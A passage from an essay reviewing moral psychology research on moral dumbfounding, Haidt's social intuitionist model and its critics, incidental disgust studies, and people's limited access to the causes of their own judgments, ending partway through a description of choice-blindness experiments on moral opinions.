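Two further experiments, which used six stories between them, also asked about emotions. Perceived risk correlated with judgments of wrongness in every story, at between 0.54 and 0.63. Disgust correlated more strongly than risk in five of the six stories. In the cousins story, the correlation was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Stanley and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have mistaken an effect of perceived risk for an effect of emotion, but their own figures fit at least as well with the possibility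 that an effect of emotion is being mistaken for an effect of perceived risk.

Their last experiment, with 636 people, tested whether thinking about risk changes how wrong people judge an act to be. Some participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Others read about three irrelevant differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated both acts as more wrong than the second group did, at 5.04 against 4.57 for the cousins' behaviour and 6.46 against 6.11 for the cannibalism.

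So drawing attention to possible harm does make people judge more harshly, which the correlations couldn't show. But the difference is less than half a point, perhaps because people who had no such reminder thought of the risks for themselves. Removing the risk would be a better test than drawing attention to it. If the cousins had known beforehand that nothing could go wrong, and readers believed this, anyone who objected mainly to the risk should become much more lenient.

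Stanley and colleagues also don't say how much risk makes an act wrong. Someone who drives sober to the shops when they could walk puts other people in some danger, but nobody condemns them for it.

### Agreeing with a reason and judging because of it

People can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. In an example from McHugh and colleagues, John suggests a swim, and his friend Pat says that getting changed and dried is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so it will be crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. The crowd can't have been why Pat said no, because he had already decided. Participants who accept a reason offered in a survey may be doing the same thing.

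McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had also stated the reason themselves, in an open-ended answer right after their first judgment. In two of the three studies, to be excluded for a reason about harm, participants also had to apply the principle elsewhere by objecting to risky activities in general, to boxing, and to contact sports such as rugby. In all three studies, the team used its own computer task and counted people as dumbfounded only if they admitted having no reason.

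The table shows how many people made that admission, out of those who remained after each exclusion.

| Who the researchers excluded | 110 people | 111 people | 502 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Only those who had also stated it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
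| As above, but for harm only those who also applied it to other risks | – | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

With the more demanding conditions, the rate returns to roughly where it started. But these conditions may be too demanding, because someone who can't state a reason may still have one, and whether such people lack reasons is the question in dispute. The questions about sport are a poor test of consistency, since a person can object to endangering a family for fun but not to rugby, where the players expect and accept bruises. Only one participant in the study of 111 people stated the harm principle, agreed with it and applied it in every case, which probably means that hardly anyone believes all risky activities are wrong. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

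The researchers' main argument for the new rule is based on participants who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 such participants agreed with at least one of the reasons for condemning it. Agreeing with a reason is therefore weak evidence that it motivates someone's judgment, as the five students who expected bad consequences but still didn't object had already suggested. Under the new rule, the researchers excluded only seven of the 125. This improvement is less meaningful than it seems, because people who think an act is fine are unlikely to volunteer a reason for condemning it.

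The same study also partly supports Royzman and colleagues, because people who saw no harm in the act and held no rule against it usually didn't condemn it. Of the 84 people who agreed with neither kind of reason, 59 saw nothing wrong with the act and 25 (30 percent) condemned it, compared with 84 percent of the other 418. These figures are very close to the 29 and 82 percent in the much smaller sample of students. But those 25 people still condemned the siblings without agreeing with either reason, and nine of them admitted that they couldn't think of one.

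### Harm inferred from wrongness

Believing in harm and condemning the act are closely linked, but either could cause the other. In 2014, the psychologists Gray, Schein and Ward reported that people see harm even in acts that seem to have no victim, such as covering a Bible with faeces. Royzman and colleagues take this to mean that people who think an act is wrong quickly and automatically infer that it does harm. They accept that the students in their own interviews may have first decided that the siblings had done wrong and then concluded that the siblings would suffer for it. But they argue that the students still sincerely believed in the harm and so did have a reason.

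On that answer, people have a reason to justify their verdict, but that reason did not cause it. If condemning the siblings leads a student to believe that their act was harmful, she is not dumbfounded, since she has an objection and believes it. But her belief in the harm did not produce her verdict, just as intuitionists would expect.

In the survey of 53 students, the researchers asked about harm four weeks after asking for a verdict, so students could have formed their beliefs about harm either before or after reaching their verdicts. The researchers found no significant link between liking to be consistent and doubting that the relationship would survive. This counts against students deliberately adjusting their beliefs to match their verdicts, but it is weaker evidence against an automatic inference, which wouldn't depend on wanting to be consistent.

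Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, hold that moral judgments rest on perceptions of harm, which vary between cultures. They describe Shweder's finding that Brahmins in India condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. An outsider sees no victim, but the Brahmins believed that eating the chicken kept the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. If people perceive this kind of harm as quickly as they perceive wrongness, neither has to come first, and the question of whether the reason preceded the verdict may have no clear answer.

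*Moral Dumbfounding* also challenges the critics on the grounds that Royzman and colleagues used only the incest story, so they never tested the original contrast, in which people struggled more with the harmless stories than with Heinz. If pressure from the experimenter fully explained dumbfounding, we might expect that pressure to affect every story equally.

The critics can explain the difference, however. An experimenter can take away people's most obvious reasons for objecting to the incest story by telling them that it contains no harm. Nobody can say that about the Heinz story, because a life is at stake, so people who discuss it keep their reasons even though they are under pressure too.

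McHugh and colleagues argue that pressure can't be the only cause, because people alone at a computer also admit to having no reason. This is evidence against explanations that depend on the awkwardness of arguing face to face. But they may still assume that they aren't allowed to give reasons about harm, because they read on the screen that Julie and Mark did not harm anyone.

### Where explanations stop

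Astuti and Bloch (2015), two anthropologists who have worked in Madagascar, think that dumbfounding is real but that the experimenters misunderstood it. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, they report that people there call incest *loza*, or calamity. They expect it to make crops fail, canoes overturn and children die, even if the couple didn't know they were related. These people usually do care about intentions. If somebody breaks a neighbour's bucket, it matters a great deal to them whether it was an accident. When the anthropologists asked why incest should cause such disasters, their informants were stumped, and mostly repeated that the taboo was necessary.

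Astuti and Bloch suggest that incest makes people imagine a society without any rules of kinship, which those people would hardly consider a human society. They think the students in Virginia may have had a similar worry. The experimenter asked about two people in a cabin, but in their view the students were imagining living in a world where brothers and sisters can have sex. The students would have become frustrated because the experimenter expected each of them to justify, alone, a rule that they regarded as belonging to everyone.

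Astuti and Bloch are interpreting other researchers' results here, and they did not question any American students to test their interpretation. The comparison is also looser than it seems. The people in Madagascar had a reason for condemning incest, which was that it causes calamities, but they couldn't say why it does. Everyone eventually reaches a reason they can't explain further. Most people would struggle to say why it is wrong to cause suffering, but we don't conclude that they have no reason to condemn torture.

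The same point applies to people who say "because it's incest". In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, six students began with declarations such as "It's immoral". When the experimenter asked them to elaborate, all six argued that incest is wrong in itself and that this was incest. McHugh and colleagues object that stating an intuition is not the same as giving a reason for it.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of reason. If Julie and Mark turned out not to be related, most people would presumably stop condemning them. The fact that they are siblings would therefore pass the removal test, and students who say "because it's incest" would be correctly reporting what produced their verdict. But they lack a further reason that would justify the rule against incest to somebody who doubts it.

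Dumbfounded people may lack a reason because they have never needed one. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* explains dumbfounding by how people learn about taboos. When people argue about whether something is wrong, they learn the reasons for condemning it. People rarely argue about incest. Someone calls it wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and changes the subject. Someone who has only had conversations like that will have little to say when an experimenter asks for reasons, whether or not emotion produced their judgment.

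A researcher can therefore use a short speech and a list of options to get people to say they have no reason, but showing that they really have none is much harder. The researcher must rule out doubts about the harm, objections to the risk or to the siblings' characters, and rules that people accept but can't defend. Doing so requires asking about each one, and people may agree with a reason only because somebody asked. Even the student who kept his verdict to the end of the interviews may have had an objection that nobody mentioned.

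## The social intuitionist model and its critics

Haidt could be right about how people judge even if dumbfounding is very rare. On his theory, a student who gives five good reasons for condemning Julie and Mark may have reached her verdict the same way as a student who gives none. Dumbfounding only makes it easier to see whether the verdict or the reasons came first, because the verdict remains after the reasons run out. The theory therefore needs other evidence, and Haidt gathered a good deal of it in his 2001 article, where he named the theory the social intuitionist model.

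Haidt claims that quick moral intuitions cause moral judgments, and that slow reasoning follows when needed. In his full definition of a moral intuition, the verdict also arrives suddenly, with a sense of liking or disliking. He defines moral reasoning as conscious, effortful and controllable mental activity that works on information about people to reach a moral judgment. Taken literally, this definition excludes post hoc reasoning, which begins when the person already has a judgment, but Haidt calls that moral reasoning too.

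Haidt regards intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition, not as emotion and thought. This matters because the best-known tests of the model manipulated an emotion.

### One disagreement, six links

Haidt divides moral judgment into six processes, or links. He briefly imagines a friend telling you how a man called Robert mistreated her, and a fuller version of that story can illustrate all six.

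Suppose Robert promised to help Anna move house, then cancelled that morning because someone offered him a football ticket. Anna reads his message and immediately feels that he has behaved badly. This is the intuitive judgment link. When her friend Ben asks what was so bad about it, she looks for reasons: Robert had promised, she had to pay a driver, and he would never have let down his football friends. This search is the post hoc reasoning link. Haidt expects people in Anna's position to look only for reasons that support their own side, and often to stop at the first one that seems to make sense.

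Anna then gives her reasons to Ben. Haidt calls this the reasoned persuasion link, but he thinks reasons persuade by triggering a new intuition in the listener, not by logical force. Ben may be indifferent to the broken promise and then feel angry when he hears that Anna spent two hours sitting on her boxes in the rain. The social persuasion link involves no reasons. Ben likes Anna, so just learning that she condemns Robert pulls him towards condemning Robert too.

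But Ben is also Robert's friend, and his own first feeling is that a man who has spent three months nursing his father deserves an afternoon off. He argues for this, Anna answers, and they go back and forth, each having intuitions, finding reasons for them and sharing those reasons. Because they like each other, their views will probably move closer together. If they had begun with strong, opposite feelings about something like abortion, Haidt would expect the discussion to change very little or to push them further apart.

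Haidt thinks the other two links are rarer. In the private reflection link, thinking about a situation sets off a second intuition that conflicts with the first. That evening, Anna imagines the months at the father's bedside and feels sorry for Robert. She may go with the stronger of the two intuitions, or use a rule to choose between them. In the reasoned judgment link, someone overrides an intuition by logic alone. Ben asks himself what he would say about a stranger who broke such a promise. He would condemn the stranger, so he decides that he must condemn Robert. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. If Ben's intuition is strong, he may hold two attitudes, saying that Robert was wrong while still feeling that he wasn't.

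Four of the six links in Haidt's model involve reasoning, and three of those can change somebody's judgment. But Haidt claims that people seldom reach or change a verdict by reasoning on their own. He describes how people judge without recommending it, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy. Because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment, he offers the model as a plausible alternative to rationalism, not as an established fact.

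### Four grounds for doubting that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt's first argument is that people evaluate things before they have time to reason about them. In experiments with words, faces and photographs, evaluation begins within a quarter of a second. People who watch someone for five seconds form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. Haidt suspects that psychologists missed this in moral judgment because they relied on interviews in which a stranger challenges every answer, which makes people reason far more than they would in ordinary conversation. His critics later made a similar objection to his own interviews, arguing that the pressure made people abandon reasons they really had.

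The second ground is that people often reason to defend a conclusion. In one experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the studies that supported their views and criticized the others. Haidt thinks that people reason like a judge rather than a lawyer only when they have time, want to be accurate, and have no prior judgment, relationship or worldview to protect.

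In *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, Guglielmo (2015) notes that most research on motivated reasoning concerns people's judgments about themselves, such as whether they are clever or healthy, while moral judgments are often about strangers. He accepts that moral views can distort later reasoning, since people think a trial was fairer when they approve of the outcome. But people are then defending a judgment they already hold, and Haidt's claim is about how they formed it.

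The third ground is that people invent explanations for what they do, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. Haidt extends this to moral reasons. People who can't observe what caused their verdict look for a reason that their culture accepts, such as "unprovoked harm is bad", and sincerely offer it as their own. He gives an example from research on children. A young child may say that an act is wrong because the person who did it will get punished, but young children also say that hitting and pulling hair are wrong when nobody is punished, and even when adults order these acts.

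The child's stated reason fails the removal test, which is good evidence that it didn't produce the verdict. But the child may still have reasoned first, perhaps thinking that hitting hurts, concluding that it was wrong, and then repeating an explanation heard from a parent. To show that no reasoning came first, a researcher would have to rule out every reason the child might have had. The dumbfounding studies had the same difficulty.

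Fourth, Haidt argues that moral behaviour depends more on emotion than on skill at moral reasoning. Psychopaths can be intelligent, know the rules and understand that they are hurting people, but they don't care. Damage to a brain region behind the bridge of the nose has a partly similar effect. Patients can still reason normally, but they feel nothing at pictures of mutilated bodies and make terrible decisions in their own lives.

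This evidence concerns what makes people act well rather than what makes them judge as they do. Haidt reports that the brain-damaged patients responded normally to hypothetical moral dilemmas. If so, people can reach ordinary moral verdicts without ordinary emotional responses, which is a difficulty for his model. But Guglielmo reports that later studies found such patients unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others. Emotion therefore seems to affect some moral verdicts and not others.

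### Disgust as a cause

A more direct way to test whether feelings cause moral judgments is to give people a feeling unrelated to the act they are judging. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) did this with hypnosis in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*. They told 64 highly hypnotizable people that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, and that they would not remember being told. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the other half.

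The participants then read six stories about misconduct, three of which contained their word. In one story, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed" by the tobacco lobby. The two versions mean the same thing, so only the hypnosis should make people judge them differently. The researchers analysed the ratings of the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these people rated the acts as more morally wrong when their word was present (73.9 on average) than when it was absent (64.7).

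The effect varied widely between the stories. The word added 24 points to the ratings of a sexual relationship between second cousins and 13 to those of the bribery, but it made no difference to the ratings of a man who ate his dead dog. The other three differences were not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 63 people, the overall gap shrank to about four points, 73.4 against 69.6. It was significant on one statistical test but not on another, and it wasn't significant for any individual story of misconduct. The researchers also asked about related topics, such as whether people approved of shopping malls, and the disgust didn't significantly affect these answers. That makes it less likely that the word had simply put people in a bad mood.

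The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, "tries to take" or "often picks" discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The average wrongness rating was 2.7 without the disgust word and 14.0 with it. Some participants found reasons to disapprove of Dan. One wrote that it seemed "like he's up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob", while a third wrote, "I don't know, it just is."

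These comments are the best evidence in the paper for post hoc reasoning, because Dan had done nothing that could have suggested the objections. But Wheatley and Haidt quote only a few people and don't say how many others wrote anything similar. A rating of 14 is also close to "not at all morally wrong", so the disgust probably wasn't enough to make most people condemn someone innocent.

Ten years later, Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined the results of 50 studies, published and unpublished, in which researchers had induced disgust before or during a moral judgment task. They separated three claims that are easy to confuse:

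- Seeing an act as immoral makes people feel disgust.
- Feeling disgust makes people judge an immoral act more harshly.
- Feeling disgust is enough to make people condemn a harmless act.

The review found reasonable, though imperfect, support for the first claim, but in that claim the judgment comes before the feeling of disgust. The 50 studies tested the second claim, that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. On average, disgust raised the severity of judgments by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the other group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if disgust had no effect. The effect was largest when researchers used tastes or smells to cause disgust.

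Even this estimate may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this bias, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is practically zero. They add that many of the studies had other flaws that could have produced a difference, so 0.11 is best treated as an upper limit.

The evidence is mixed on whether disgust affects moral judgment only in certain people. Guglielmo describes one set of experiments in which a foul smell or a disgusting film made judgments harsher only among people who were very aware of their own bodily sensations. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016) reports two studies, with 1,412 people in total, in which this kind of sensitivity made no difference and disgust had no direct effect on how severely people judged.

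Even a sample this large can't rule out a very small effect. If half the participants had been in the disgusted group and the true effect were 0.11, the combined data would give a statistically significant result only slightly more than half the time. But an effect that small can't explain why most people condemn Julie and Mark.

Haidt can reply that an intuition isn't the same as a feeling of disgust. People may condemn the siblings immediately, without reasoning, and feel disgusted as a result. This fits his definition of intuition and all the evidence in this section, though he would have to give up the part of the theory that researchers had found easiest to test. They can induce disgust with hypnosis or a bad smell, but nobody has an equally simple way to create a moral intuition that involves no particular emotion.

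### Reasoning as a cause

If people rarely change their verdicts by reasoning, the quality of an argument shouldn't matter much, especially for incest. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people the story of Julie and Mark, followed by either a weak or a strong argument that what the siblings did was acceptable. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. The strong one was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can lead to birth defects, so the disgust isn't a good reason to condemn siblings who use contraception. Some people could answer immediately, while others had to think for a while first.

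The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had been given time to think. We would expect this if they were following the argument. An intuition should come just as quickly either way, and if people were only deferring to whoever wrote the argument, its quality shouldn't have mattered.

Haidt could call the result reasoned persuasion, since the argument came from somebody else, and say that the extra time let a new intuition form. But it is hard to say what that intuition would be. The strong argument gives people a reason to distrust the feeling they already have, not a more sympathetic view of the siblings. Still, the experiment used only one story and arguments that the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show that people often think of such arguments themselves.

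Another approach is to compare people who are more and less inclined to reflect. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) gave this test to several hundred American adults and asked them about various kinds of misconduct.

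The researchers wanted to know whether people would consider an act wrong whatever their society thought of it. Selling counterfeit concert tickets cheats the buyers in any society, whereas going to work in pyjamas breaks a rule that could easily have been different. To tell these apart, people have to imagine a society in which everyone accepts the act, and put aside what they know about their own. The researchers expected more reflective people to be better at this. They also expected passionate kissing between an adult brother and sister to be judged like wearing pyjamas to work, because nobody is cheated or hurt.

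As expected, people who scored higher on the puzzles tended to reserve the judgment "wrong whatever society thinks" for harmful acts, while people who scored lower applied it more widely. Differences in politics, age, education, attitudes to sex and sensitivity to gut feelings didn't fully explain this pattern. The researchers argue that Haidt's theory doesn't predict it, because if people reason only to defend their intuitions, reflective people should be better at defending their moral views but hold much the same views as everyone else.

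But the study measured a general tendency to reflect, not whether anyone reflected on the kissing siblings. Reflective people may have different intuitions, perhaps because they grew up among people who discussed moral questions and tolerated unusual behaviour. In that case, the finding could be true even if every participant answered by intuition.

The study also raises doubt about what the original experiments measured. Royzman and colleagues describe earlier research in which 53 percent of participants thought that consensual incest should be legal in the United States, and many of those who disapproved appealed to custom and tradition. Guglielmo adds that studies of Haidt's model usually ask whether an act is "wrong", not whether it is "morally wrong". In one survey, 45 percent of people said there was something wrong with couples French kissing in public. Some people who call Julie and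 Mark's behaviour wrong may likewise mean only that people aren't supposed to do that.

Cognitive load also affects some moral judgments, though it should leave people's verdicts unchanged if Haidt is right. Guglielmo reviews experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and others on dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Under load, participants took longer to approve of the killing, but no longer to reject it. In another study, participants under load approved of it less often. Reasoning therefore seems to contribute to approval. These dilemmas are unusually difficult, and Haidt expects people to reason when their intuitions conflict. But the participants in Greene's experiment approved of direct, violent harm about 60 percent of the time, so if approval takes reasoning, philosophers aren't the only people who reason this way.

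### Intuitions with a past

These experiments all measure what happens in the minutes around a judgment. Several critics think this is the wrong period to study, because reasoning may have shaped the judgment long before then.

In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003), the psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argue that people can influence their own intuitions by choosing what to pay attention to, how to think about it, and which situations to put themselves in. Suppose a man reads a book about farming and concludes that eating pork is wrong. He still enjoys bacon, so he watches films about slaughterhouses and spends time with vegetarians. A year later, the smell of bacon revolts him. When a friend eats it, he immediately judges that to be wrong. He may not be able to say much in defence of this judgement on the spot, but it results from his earlier reasoning. Pizarro and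 Bloom also note that people deliberate at length about real dilemmas, which laboratory stories about strangers don't capture.

In his reply, *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks* (2003), Haidt accepted that people can train their intuitions, and the disagreement is mostly about how often they do. In his 2001 article, he had described moral intuitions as partly innate and then shaped by culture, especially among peers in late childhood and adolescence. Half-hour experiments can't show how often people also train their intuitions by reasoning. Researchers would need to follow people for years and record what they had thought about before their reactions changed.

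Saltzstein and Kasachkoff (2004) objected that Haidt treats social influence as little more than going along with others, and overlooks how reasons can persuade people. Haidt replied in *The Emotional Dog Gets Mistaken for a Possum* (2004) that they had attacked a simplified version of his model. The reply is largely fair, since reasoned persuasion is one of the model's four main links.

Part of their objection still holds, however. Suppose Ben starts to blame Robert after learning that Robert had made Anna a promise. Haidt would say that this information triggered a new intuition. Even so, if Ben would not have blamed Robert without the promise, the promise is the reason he changed his mind, and he would be right to say so. An intuition can respond to a reason, so showing that a judgment was intuitive doesn't show that the reason someone gives for it is false.

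In *Will the Real Moral Judgment Please Stand Up?* (2009), Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine question whether an intuition counts as a moral judgment. They argue that only someone who can examine their reactions, and endorse or reject them, makes moral judgments in the full sense. They draw on research into prejudice. Stereotypes may come to mind automatically in people committed to treating others equally, but these people can often stop the stereotypes from affecting their decisions. On this view, people can keep their judgments in line with their reasons without having reasoned their way to each one, much as a driver controls a car while paying little attention to the steering.

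Haidt's model allows for cases like this, in which someone overrides an intuition but still feels it, though he regards them as uncommon. Kennett and Fine can answer that a person who goes along with an intuition may also be exercising control, if they would have overridden it had they seen a reason to. An experimenter can detect that kind of control only by giving participants such a reason. The interviewers in the dumbfounding studies tried to do that, but participants may not have thought the reasons were good.

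Peter Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that intuitions can be intelligent in their own right. He describes the emotional system as a sophisticated learning system that builds up information about risks, rewards and other people from long experience and turns it into feelings. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say which signs she has noticed. Similarly, a person who is uneasy about Julie and Mark may be drawing on a lifetime of seeing what happens when people risk important relationships. If so, her intuition rests on evidence even though she can't say what it is.

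In *Educated Intuitions* (2012), Hanno Sauer thinks that moral reasoning can become habitual intuition through repetition. Someone learning chess works out each move, but after years of practice sees good moves at a glance. The moral judgment becomes automatic but stays rational, because the person's earlier reasoning shaped it and later reasoning can correct it.

Both arguments weaken the inference that someone who judged instantly had no reasons. But they show only that intuitions can carry past learning, not that a particular intuition does. People also pick up prejudices from long experience, and those feel just as immediate. Railton's account requires that the experience was a good guide to what matters, and Sauer's requires some earlier reasoning. Most people have never thought carefully about incest, and few have seen how sex between siblings affects them.

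### How a taboo becomes automatic

In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (2021), McHugh and colleagues offer an account of habit that doesn't depend on earlier reasoning. They argue that people judge an act to be wrong much as they sort other things into categories. A person who travels a lot becomes quick at recognizing things to pack in a suitcase. No rule defines this category, and a toothbrush belongs in it only when someone is packing, but with practice the traveller no longer has to think about it. Similarly, each time someone treats an act as wrong, or sees other people do so, the act becomes easier to categorize as wrong.

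People get plenty of practice at judging taboo acts but almost none at defending their judgments, because they rarely discuss such acts. Their judgments become quick and stable, while their reasons stay poorly developed. This can happen without disgust or any mental process specific to morality.

McHugh and colleagues compare dumbfounding to the difficulty people have explaining how they apply ordinary categories. In one line of research, people struggled to explain why they had or hadn't classified an imaginary creature as a cat. People are also often surprised to find that they can't explain how something works. If dumbfounding belongs with these cases, it is evidence more about the limits of explanation than about morality.

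Research suggests that people are more lenient towards their friends than towards strangers, and McHugh and colleagues expect people to condemn what a friend did rather than the friend. But on this account, each time Ben excuses Robert for breaking a promise, he gets some practice at treating broken promises as acceptable, so he should eventually become more lenient towards strangers who break promises too. Haidt's model doesn't obviously imply this, so testing this prediction would be useful.

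The evidence on dumbfounding itself gives this account less support. If people lack reasons because they have never discussed an act, they should admit to having none much more often about incest and cannibalism than about theft or killing. In the Chinese and Indian samples described earlier, McHugh's own team found no significant difference between the two taboo stories and the other two. Part of the explanation may be that pushing a man in front of a trolley is an unfamiliar way to kill someone. But if any unusual story can count as something people haven't discussed, it is hard to say what result would count against the account.

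It also shows a gap in the argument about educated intuitions. The man who gave up bacon and the student who condemns incest may both judge instantly and be unable to explain why. An experimenter who meets them for half an hour can't tell that he once had an argument for his judgment and she never did.

### How much an intuition contains

Recent reviewers accept that people react very quickly to moral events, but they doubt that these reactions are moral judgments. Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, separates four things that researchers had often grouped together: evaluating something as good or bad, judging that a norm permits or forbids it, judging that an act was morally wrong, and blaming someone for it.

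Evaluations are the fastest. Brain activity shows the first signs of them 300 to 600 milliseconds after a person sees something morally significant, and people can consciously report that an event was bad after about 1.6 seconds. Judging that an act was wrong takes more information, because the person has to recall a norm, recognize that someone acted intentionally, and see that the act broke the norm. People can still do this quickly if the case is simple. In one experiment, most people could decide in about half a second whether a single word named something morally wrong. When they had to answer within that time, they wrongly condemned about a third of the neutral acts, compared with 10 percent when they had slightly longer.

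This creates a problem for Haidt's central claim. If moral intuitions are only evaluations, they are as fast and automatic as he says, but people need further steps to reach a verdict such as "Robert was wrong to cancel". If intuitions include those steps, they can produce the verdict, but they start to resemble the reasoning they were supposed to replace. Haidt could reasonably answer that the extra steps are unconscious and so don't count as reasoning by his definition. His claim would then be less dramatic, because people would be processing information about norms, intentions and sometimes motives before they judge, without being aware of it.

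Guglielmo reaches a similar view by a different argument. The evidence that feelings directly cause judgments comes mostly from studies of disgust, where the effect is tiny or absent, and the evidence that people can't justify their judgments comes mostly from sexual and other taboos. By contrast, people get angry about what someone meant to do, and they can usually explain why. He concludes that dumbfounding may be much less common outside the kind of story researchers have used to produce it.

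Malle suggests that psychologists measure how fast a judgment is, how automatic it is, and how much the person knows about where it came from, instead of asking which judgments are intuitions, since these properties don't always go together. When Anna reads Robert's message, she may sense that something bad has happened before she finishes it. To blame him, she also has to understand that he chose to cancel and could have come. If Ben asks her why she blames Robert, she will probably mention those facts, and she may well be right that they are the reason.

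## Human reasons that did not cause the judgment

Anna could also be wrong about why she blames Robert for cancelling on the day she moved house. When Ben asks her, her answer could fail to give the real cause in four ways:

- No reason: she says "It was just wrong" and can't add anything.
- False report: she says, and believes, that she blames Robert for breaking his promise. In fact she would have shrugged it off if she had slept better.
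- Chosen principle: she has never liked Robert. She tells Ben that a promise is a promise, although last month she defended a friend who broke one.
- Tacit principle: she always judges people more harshly for breaking a promise for fun than for breaking one to help somebody. That is why she blames Robert, but she can't name the difference when Ben asks why she forgave someone else.

Someone who follows a consistent rule without being able to state it is in a much better position than someone who has no reason at all, but psychologists often group the two together. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite both the dumbfounding interviews and experiments on tacit principles as evidence that people can't give a rational basis for many of their strong moral convictions. People who report a false cause or choose a convenient principle, by contrast, have no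 trouble giving reasons, so an interviewer may not notice that anything is wrong.

In the largest study by McHugh and colleagues, nine of the 502 participants condemned Julie and Mark without offering or accepting any reason. These nine are still the best evidence that people sometimes have no reason for a moral judgment. When people do give a reason, researchers can show that it did not cause the judgment only if they have an independent way of knowing what did.

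### Sincere reports of the wrong cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name can give it at once but can't say how they remembered it. Yet when asked why they like a friend, they answer fluently. Nisbett and Wilson thought that such answers are guesses. People have general theories about what makes someone like a friend or choose a job, and they report whichever cause seems plausible.

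In one of their experiments, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was best. They picked the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by the psychologists Bem and McConnell. People who write an essay against their own view, and believe they chose to do so, tend to move towards the view in the essay. Bem and McConnell asked such people what they had thought a week earlier. The participants gave their new opinion as their earlier one and reported no change. Because they didn't know their opinion had changed, they could hardly have explained why.

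Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons, but thought this was only because their theory about the cause happens to be correct. If Anna correctly guesses that the broken promise made her angry, her explanation is still faithful, even if she worked it out the same way Ben would have.

Critics have argued that the evidence makes people look more ignorant of their reasons than they are. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and suggested that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. Nisbett and Wilson had also taken it as a sign of poor self-knowledge when participants and outside observers explained the participants' behaviour in the same way. The paper objected that the two groups would also agree if both were right.

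Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of research and concluded that psychologists have given unconscious influences too large a role, partly because they often measure awareness badly. The stockings show how this can happen. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers the latest one unless it seems worse. She will usually choose the pair on the right. If the interviewer asks whether its position affected her, she will say no, because she paid no attention to position. It affected her only through the order in which she looked, which the interviewer didn't ask about.

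Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They add that it is hard to tell whether a process was unconscious or the person just couldn't report it. To judge stated reasons, it is enough to know that the person couldn't report the process. The shopper who says she chose the pair on the right for its softer knit is mistaken about the cause, whether or not the real cause was unconscious.

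### Defending an opinion one never gave

Nisbett and Wilson's article became famous, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme was continuing its work. They had developed a method that could continue it, called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose for something they didn't choose. When the person explains the choice, the researchers don't need to work out what caused it, because the person never made it.

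In the first of these experiments, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

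Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

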